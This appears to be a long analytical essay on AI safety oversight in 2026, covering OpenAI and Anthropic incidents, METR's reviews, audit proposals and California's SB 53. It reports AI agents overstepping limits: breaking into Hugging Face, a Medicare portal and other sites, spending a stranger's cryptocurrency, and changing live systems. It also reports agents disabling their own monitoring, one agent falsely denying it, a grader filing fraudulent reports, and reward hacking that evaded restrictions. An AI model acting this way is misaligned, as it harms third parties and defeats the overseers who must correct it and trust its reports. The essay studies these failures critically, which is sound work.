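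The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, looked for these tiers in the safety documents for OpenAI's next major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It found none and accused the company of breaking the law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

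OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer policy as an explanation of how existing practices meet legal requirements. This answer is fair for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, but not for loss of control or manipulation, which the older framework does not track.

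Anyone can confirm that the published documents omit the tiers, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's staff assigned them internally. If they did, the company made the assessment but failed to publish it. Dated internal assessments would settle the question.

The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated High risk for cyberattacks. The group said OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour that its framework requires at that level (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said the model's safety report had clarified it.

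The ambiguity was real, since in 2025 AI Lab Watch had also been unsure when that requirement applied. But OpenAI published its clarification with the model, so it decided what the rule meant just when the rule should have constrained the company.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In mid-July 2026 its security team found an AI agent inside its systems, shut it out and announced the intrusion. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could hack, and they had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

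OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, to measure their full ability. That is a sensible way to run such a test, but it left fewer layers of protection. The company was relying on what it called a "highly isolated environment" and on staff noticing if something went wrong.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report that OpenAI published five weeks later. Together with the earlier disclosure, it gives this sequence:

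- **Late May.** An OpenAI team saw agents going online when they weren't allowed to.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Staff on call traced it to the agents and decided that the test could continue.
- **Mid-July.** Agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- **19 July.** Agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of its security monitoring tools.
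- **21 July.** OpenAI disclosed the breach.
- **26 August.** OpenAI disclosed the warnings from May and June.

The monitoring layer raised the alert on 27 June, about three weeks before OpenAI traced the breach to its own models. The alert gave the people who received it a reason to stop the test, but they did not. If CNN's sources are right, repeated warnings about old target data before the Minab strike also went unheeded. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". To judge OpenAI's staff fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts they handled that month and how many proved harmless.

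Much of the activity also fell outside OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explains that before July this monitoring concentrated on models in internal use and on the largest training runs, and left out some other runs in which models could use tools. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for Critical models, and OpenAI had not yet classed any model as Critical. A review before release could not have helped either, because nobody planned to release the prototype.

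OpenAI has since changed the rule for alerts. When the new monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On paper, this is a much stronger gate than in June, when the test went on because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Evidence that it works in practice would include the number of such alerts and how often the teams paused the activity.

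OpenAI also found that some of its training had made the problem worse by sometimes rewarding agents for completing tasks in unintended ways. Rewarding behaviour in training makes it more likely to recur, so the company was training some agents to get around restrictions, even though it relied on restrictions to contain them.

OpenAI did fairly well on disclosure. It traced the breach on 20 July and said so the next day, although the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Hugging Face had already announced a break-in, so OpenAI had little choice about whether the public would hear of one. The warnings from May and June are better evidence of candour, since only OpenAI knew about them.

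### The Medicare portal

When nobody on the other side noticed an intrusion, disclosure took far longer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent had the task of researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages released in parliament. All dates are Australian:

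| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |

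The first 54 days of the delay passed because OpenAI's monitoring missed the breach at the time. Its staff knew about the breach during the next 29 days, so that part of the delay was the company's decision. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that links to OpenAI's own account, reports that the company had wanted to finish its investigation first and later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

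While OpenAI waited for a complete account, it knew for four weeks about a flaw in a government server that the government did not know about. The flaw was still there in September, so somebody else could have used it in that time. Waiting is a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but a two-line warning would have been enough to start repairs.

OpenAI then sent its email to a public tip address that Services Australia checked once a day. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, so the Australian government caused some of the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

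The damage seems to have been limited. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, personal information or credentials, and that the agent had deleted nothing. This account comes from the company responsible, although the agency could check it against the portal's logs.

### Nineteen published cases

On 16 September OpenAI announced a voluntary scheme for reporting cases in which its models had acted against its intentions. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. A month later there were 19 cases, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). They dated from January to 6 October, but most were from May or June, and OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later.

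The four newest cases in that count all happened in June. OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September, and it classed two as "critical". In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website after the site blocked its first request. In the other, an agent looking up public data changed an organisation's live systems. A third agent needed money to complete a task and paid with cryptocurrency from a wallet that did not belong to OpenAI's testers.

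Two of these agents had left warnings in the logs of written reasoning that such models produce as they work. The hospital log contained repeated questions about whether the downloading was ethical. The payment log contained a question about permission, followed by a description of the funds as "effectively abandoned". A person or program reading those logs in June could have stopped the tasks, or at least reported them, within days. The logs were an unusually good process record, much more detailed than a ticked box on a surgical checklist, but they provided no protection while nobody was reading them.

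The hospital case had a second check that also failed. Another AI model graded the agent's answers, marking some correct and others incorrect, but it didn't consistently treat the unauthorised access as a problem. Such a grader can reward an agent for a right answer obtained in a forbidden way. In the 6 October case, a model working as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation. Developers increasingly use AI to check AI because people can't read billions of logs, but a grader that resembles the model it grades may share its faults.

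On 20 October, OpenAI reported two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to the ABC News story *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One of the agents then falsely denied having done it. OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent in completing their tasks, but said it had no satisfying explanation. These cases are more worrying than the backlog from June because they happened after the company had strengthened its monitoring, but OpenAI found them much sooner.

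### What outside researchers found

OpenAI's list was incomplete when outsiders began to look. On 23 September the research nonprofit Transluce reported that agents it linked to OpenAI had also attacked a crime statistics agency in New South Wales, the website Data USA and a digital library at the University of New Mexico. Transluce traced two attacks directly to the group of agents behind the Hugging Face breach, according to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026). One of them was on the Australian health agency that the Medicare agent had tried first. The documents released in Canberra two months later also record an attempt on that agency, which is some evidence that Transluce's method works.

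Transluce found strong evidence of such activity from March, and weaker evidence from November 2025. It also found signs that the activity continued until at least 16 September, four weeks after OpenAI announced its stricter controls.

The controls may not have worked, or some of the later activity may not have been OpenAI's. Weaker models may also have been running outside the new monitoring, which OpenAI said in August it required for models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to the report. By 26 September it had acknowledged that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described an "extensive and ongoing review", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026).

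Two further investigations followed within days. Transluce's second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), describes failed hacking attempts on a US Department of Education site and on Canada's national archive, along with aggressive probing of many other government sites. The researchers found no instance of agents reaching non-public information. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, counted 55 websites from which OpenAI's agents had taken data, mostly public, between March and 20 September.

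Most of this activity was much less serious than the Hugging Face breach, and the count of 55 websites does not mean 55 break-ins. But the activity is important evidence about monitoring. Transluce's second report relied on two public web services that had kept traces of the agents' requests, and Asymmetric published within days of starting. If outsiders could find six months of activity that quickly from public traces, OpenAI, which also had its own logs, could have looked for it too.

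### Anthropic's incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had also got into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access.

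The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes four incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. All four incidents occurred in evaluations built by the same partner, so they are a fairly clear common-cause failure, in which one wrong setting turned several supposedly harmless exercises into real attacks.

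The wrong setting does not fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic later edited the record of one incident to make it clearer to the model that it was not in a simulation, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic published this result itself. It judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to the exercises they had been given, worked alone and did not try to hide what they had done. It considered such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

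On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a case that involved no hacking. Its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages on 18 July. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a killing. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) also reports a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

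Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the event, almost exactly as long as Australia waited for OpenAI. The police responded that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", according to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

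The tip did little damage, but the failure was easy to foresee. A model that fills in forms on random live websites will eventually reach one where a false entry matters. A reviewer could have caught this before the test began, without advanced monitoring, by asking what would happen on the worst possible page.

### When companies held back

The record also contains decisions to stop or delay. The clearest came in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations to secure their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic did this before any known harm and presumably lost revenue as a result, so some check inside the company was effective.

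It is less clear that the check came from Anthropic's published policy. None of the four thresholds in the July version specifically concerns hacking, so the company may have acted at its own discretion. Outsiders also can't know what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June. The law firm's briefing also describes a halt to Mythos 5 that month as a "federal suspension", so the halt may be evidence of government pressure rather than of a company gate.

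In a statement on 18 August, OpenAI confirmed that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported the pause the same day. It emerged on 2 September that Anthropic had also temporarily paused some advanced training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

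The companies spent money and time on these pauses, which makes the pauses more convincing than a promise. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring alone uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. But both pauses followed break-ins. They show that the companies will stop in response to a public embarrassment, but a safety gate is supposed to prevent the damage. Anthropic also acted after the damage when it decided to suspend live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which it announced with its October report.

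One OpenAI decision looks more like a gate working as designed. On 7 August the company determined that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and kept many Astra tests and training runs on hold until they met stricter security standards. A threshold in the published framework led to extra safeguards before anyone reported harm from that model's release. However, OpenAI did the assessment itself, three weeks after the Hugging Face breach, when its staff were presumably alert to the danger. It released Astra in September.

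Anthropic has since built an automatic gate for its test environments. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a classifier looks for attempts to escape a test or use unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This avoids the weakness of OpenAI's June alert, which depended on someone deciding to intervene. Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of its own test software to reach forbidden resources. The search found wrong settings that models had used, but none had led to a breach elsewhere.

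### The cases side by side

| Case | When | Who found it | Delay before disclosure | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No published risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and Astra (alleged) | June to September | Midas Project | None, since the documents were public | "Confident" that it complied |
| Hugging Face breach | July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | One day after OpenAI traced it; about three months for the first warning signs | Some signals could have led to an earlier response |
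| Medicare portal breach | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 83 days until it told the agency | Should have shared findings sooner |
| Payment from someone else's wallet | 26 June | OpenAI, in September | More than three months | Tighter security and wider monitoring |
| Probing of other websites | March to September | Transluce and Asymmetric Security | Up to six months | Review under way |
| Agents weakening OpenAI's monitoring | Autumn | OpenAI | Apparently short | No satisfying explanation |
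| Attacks during Anthropic's hacking tests | By July | Anthropic | Unclear | Wrong setting, narrow misbehaviour |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic | 81 days until it told the police | Suspended live internet access in evaluations |
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview | April | Anthropic's own decision | None | Cited the model's hacking ability |
| Pause in OpenAI's training | July and August | OpenAI's own decision | A few weeks at most | Needed time to strengthen safeguards |

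Most of these entries rest on what the companies chose to publish, so the table is a poor guide to which of them is safer. Suppose two developers each have 20 serious incidents in a year. One searches its logs thoroughly and publishes all 15 incidents it finds, while the other barely looks and finds two. The first will appear to have more than seven times as many incidents, and a journalist comparing the two lists would probably wrongly single out the more careful developer.

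*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that the evaluation group METR compiled largely from public sources, includes 21 incidents from recent Anthropic safety documents and three from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking the companies by that list would have put Anthropic far behind OpenAI. But by October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own, many from months when it had reported almost nothing. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or catch.

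Most of OpenAI's 19 cases come from May and June, which could mean that its agents behaved worst then, or that its investigators searched those months most thoroughly after the July breach. Transluce found activity in March, which suggests that the search explains at least part of this pattern. A shortage of published cases from November would not yet be evidence that the new controls work, because OpenAI took about two months to find the Medicare breach.

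Successful gates may also be undercounted. A company has little reason to announce that a reviewer rejected a risky experiment, and the rejection leaves no victim to report it. The public therefore hears about restrictions too big to hide, such as a model that customers can't buy, and about failures that somebody noticed, but not about the many ordinary decisions in between.

There is also no usable denominator for calculating how often such incidents occur. The closest is Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, which would give a rate of about one in 120 million for four incidents. But most of those transcripts presumably had nothing to do with hacking or a faulty internet setting. By July Anthropic had reviewed about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. If all four incidents were among them, the rate would be about one in 35,000, more than 3,000 times as high. Even that group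 would include many tests with the correct settings, in which this failure could not have occurred. The most informative figures would be the number of runs in the wrongly connected environment and the share in which a model attacked something real.

OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs, which raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. The record doesn't show how many alerts its staff received or how many tests they stopped. Ignoring one alert out of two would suggest that staff were reluctant to intervene, while ignoring one out of 5,000 might be a lower error rate than banks achieve.

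## What can outsiders inspect at AI companies today?

AI developers hold most of the figures that would show how well their safety gates work, such as how many alerts staff receive and how many tests they stop. Outsiders can see these figures if a company offers access, a law compels it to, or an employee discloses them. Voluntary access has produced some of the most detailed evidence so far, especially at Anthropic. The company has repeatedly shown internal material to METR, the nonprofit that compiled the list of agent incidents.

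### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's closest look at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a year of one person's work. Anthropic also provided test scores for unreleased models. METR did not ask to try those models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

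METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. A model may be helping to build its successor before customers hear of it, so anyone who relies on release dates learns late what the company can do.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other calculation methods gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The team guessed that AI accounted for about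 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic's staff gave a much more dramatic answer in informal polls, though to a different question. On average, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and many experiments lead nowhere. An evaluator who had only interviewed staff could have got a very misleading number.

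### Low risk, for a reason that may not last

Two weeks before METR published that assessment, three of its researchers reviewed a different part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the risk that models pursuing unintended aims could cause a catastrophe, which Anthropic had rated low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

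Similarly, a clinic could have a low injury rate because its pharmacy stocked no drugs strong enough to hurt anyone. Its dose checks would explain little of that rate, and the clinic would need to examine them properly before ordering stronger drugs. Anthropic is making its models more capable about twice as fast as before, so a judgement that depends on their limited capabilities could soon be out of date.

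The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the private version of the Risk Report. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. However, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring, one of its main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

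METR had agreed with Anthropic's conclusion once before while finding its evidence inadequate. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what had happened since, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

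An outside reviewer with access to the details can find such errors, and Anthropic planned to revise its report in response. But before a model's release, when only Anthropic's staff can use it, reviewers can learn almost nothing from an absence of public reports. For such a model, METR would have had to rely much more on the survey it had criticised.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

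A doubling in the pace of AI progress is one way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

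The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two. But "not yet" suggests that the company was still some distance below two, when its own staff thought it might already have reached that figure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the early-warning threshold.

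On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR's findings may have hurried this decision, but the private report shows that the company was already close to it in August. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further than Anthropic, saying that the threshold seemed to have "already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

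The disagreement is hard to settle because the measurement is imprecise, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to either side of two. If Anthropic had to act as soon as it could not rule out a doubling, it had to act when the central estimate was still well below two. If it could wait until the whole interval was above two, the central estimate would have to reach about 2.5, assuming the interval kept the same proportions. The policy would be easier to check if it stated which rule applies.

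### What did the redactions hide?

For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could share its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss. Even so, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

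Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help competitors, and anyone who worries about a race between developers should also worry about publishing it. But Anthropic has a conflict of interest in judging this, because the same details might also show whether its Risk Report was too optimistic.

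Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents outside evaluators as the answer to this problem. The evaluators see what the public can't, then publish their conclusions with as much evidence as possible. That makes sense, but readers have to trust an evaluator instead of the company, and a second evaluator can't easily repeat the work. Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's cooperation and suggested that Congress subpoena the full assessment. Officials could then read the evidence, and competitors wouldn't see it unless someone leaked it.

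People also drop the qualifications from a conclusion when the evidence behind it is missing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's estimate covered well-specified tasks, had a wide range, and compared the present with a period of 19 months.

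Preparing for an outside review can reveal problems that a company's own checks missed, whether or not the review is published. In July, Anthropic used an AI agent to search its hacking tests for cases in which a model had got into a real system. The agent found only three of the four cases because the search had missed a set of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found the fourth case, from January. The company widened its search to hundreds of millions of transcripts only after that.

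### Is METR a real check?

In October Anthropic began giving METR staff what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, though Anthropic can still require some redactions. The company also uses the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. It has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

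Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared evaluators such as METR to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, citing its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

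METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it received free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. It therefore had no fee to give it a reason to please Anthropic, as ordinary auditors do with their clients. But METR needs Anthropic's permission to come back, which could give it a similar reason.

So far, METR's judgement looks more independent than its position. It has published three conclusions that a company would not choose: Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, its monitoring seemed weaker than its public report suggested, and its models might have crossed a threshold without the company saying so. But all of the METR reviews discussed here also agreed that the risk was low. Nobody knows what would happen to METR's access if it concluded that the risk was high and that Anthropic should stop.

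Gyges has a stronger argument about authority. METR can criticise a decision but can't delay it, so its reviews are not safety gates. Even a legal power to intervene might not be enough, since TD Bank's regulators had one and executives still put off the repairs for years.

### Proposals for proper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such reviews routine. It defines an audit as a review in which outside experts with secure access to non-public information verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. It recommends that audits cover the whole company, including internal deployment and how the company makes safety decisions, because a model can do harm without being put on sale. The attack on Hugging Face later that year was an example of such harm.

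The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much confidence each one deserves:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice in early 2026, and the proposed starting point for all leading developers |
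| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on what the company says | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

METR's October review relied on a single document from Anthropic and seems close to AAL-1. The November assessment involved much of the access AAL-2 would require, but covered only one subject. Neither could have ruled out that the company was withholding something important, although there is no sign that it was.

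In 2025, Homewood, Williams and colleagues, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), made a narrower proposal in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. An independent reviewer would check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The reviewer could have resolved the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers by asking to see the dated assessments. There would be much less to check in a promise such as Google DeepMind's, that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". A company with a weak framework could also pass easily, so it would help to have someone assess the framework too.

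Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that reviews could create security risks, cost money and damage a company's reputation. Each additional person with access to a developer's secrets could leak them. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Where that is too risky, an AI model could summarise the material for the auditors, though a summary is weaker evidence than the material itself, particularly if the company's own model writes it. Brundage and colleagues also propose publishing a redacted report while giving the full one to the board and sometimes to regulators, who could at least judge whether the redactions were reasonable.

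The direct cost seems manageable for the largest developers, given that METR's deepest assessment took about half a person-year. It would be a heavier burden for smaller companies, which is a reason to ask less of those whose models are less capable. The shortage of qualified people may be harder to overcome. Since a November 2026 report on California's AI law came out, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods between jobs in industry and jobs in auditing, which would make auditors more independent but also reduce the number available.

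An audit can go out of date within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when they are no longer met. Under that rule, METR's agreement that the risk was low because capabilities were limited could have lapsed automatically when Anthropic's staff began using a much stronger model. The paper also recommends a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB in financial auditing, so that AI auditing doesn't become a box-ticking exercise.

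Nearly 50 people contributed to the paper, including some who work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR, Transluce and Apollo Research. Those contributors know the practical problems well, but their organisations could gain from a rule requiring audits. The paper notes that not every contributor endorses all of it.

### What can't tests of behaviour establish?

More access would help less if nobody knew what to look for. Giving a personal view in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that evaluators are ready to "verify" or "audit" the risk of losing control of AI. Companies seldom make structured, standard claims that somebody could prove true or false, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught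 the models to do well on those tests. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop better standards.

A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. Suppose that a model with sound aims passes a safety test 99% of the time, and one that is faking good behaviour passes 97% of the time. If the chance that a model is faking starts at 10%, one pass should lower it only to about 9.8%. Twenty passes would lower it only to about 7%, even if each were independent evidence, which is unlikely when the same model takes similar tests. A pass is weak evidence because both kinds of model usually pass, and the drone footage of the Razzo family's house had the same weakness.

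Tests of behaviour are much better at showing what a model can do than what it aims to do. If a model breaks into a well-protected system, it has that ability, whatever its aims. A failed attempt is less conclusive, because the model may be holding back or the testers may not have brought out its full ability. This helps explain why METR had more confidence in the limits of Anthropic's models than in their alignment. Evidence from outside the model, such as logs of what staff did after an alert, doesn't depend on the model's aims, and auditors already know how to examine such records.

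### What does California's law require?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part;
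- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use;
- report certain serious incidents to that office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe the redactions. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could still check it.

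SB 53 turned some voluntary promises into enforceable duties. Before the law, a critic who noticed that OpenAI had not published its risk tiers could only have accused it of breaking its word. The law still doesn't require an independent auditor to check whether OpenAI follows its own rules.

The duty to report incidents did not reach the Hugging Face breach, because the law as passed defines a critical safety incident so narrowly:

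| Incident that developers must report | Did the Hugging Face breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), causing death or injury | No, nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage | No, the known damage was far smaller |
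| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No, even if OpenAI had lost control |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this | Not clearly, since getting past restrictions is not the same as deceiving the developer |

The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring may come closer to meeting the last definition, because one falsely denied doing so. But someone would still have to show that the catastrophic risk had risen, and the company would usually be the first to judge that.

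Legislators had some reason to set a high bar. An office that received a report of every odd action by an AI agent could soon have more than it could read, as TD Bank's compliance team did with reports from its branches. But a definition that mostly requires deaths or injuries leaves out near misses that could show how to prevent a disaster. A middle course would require a short report whenever a model gets into an outside system without permission, however little damage it does.

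*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, supports the law's general approach. Because companies know most about the technology, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, but gives public bodies some power to verify what they say. The report recommends that California strengthen its system of outside evaluation, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also argues that early choices, such as how much detail a framework must contain and how officials sort incident reports, will shape the system for years. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

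The case for this approach is that the state can gather evidence before it commits to detailed rules that may soon be out of date. So far the state has relied heavily on trust. The public learned most about the breaches of 2026 from the companies' voluntary disclosures, the victims and independent researchers.

### What can the European Commission do?

The European Commission has stronger powers over the same companies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to The Next Web, it can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the European Union, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, so unlike METR it doesn't need an invitation.

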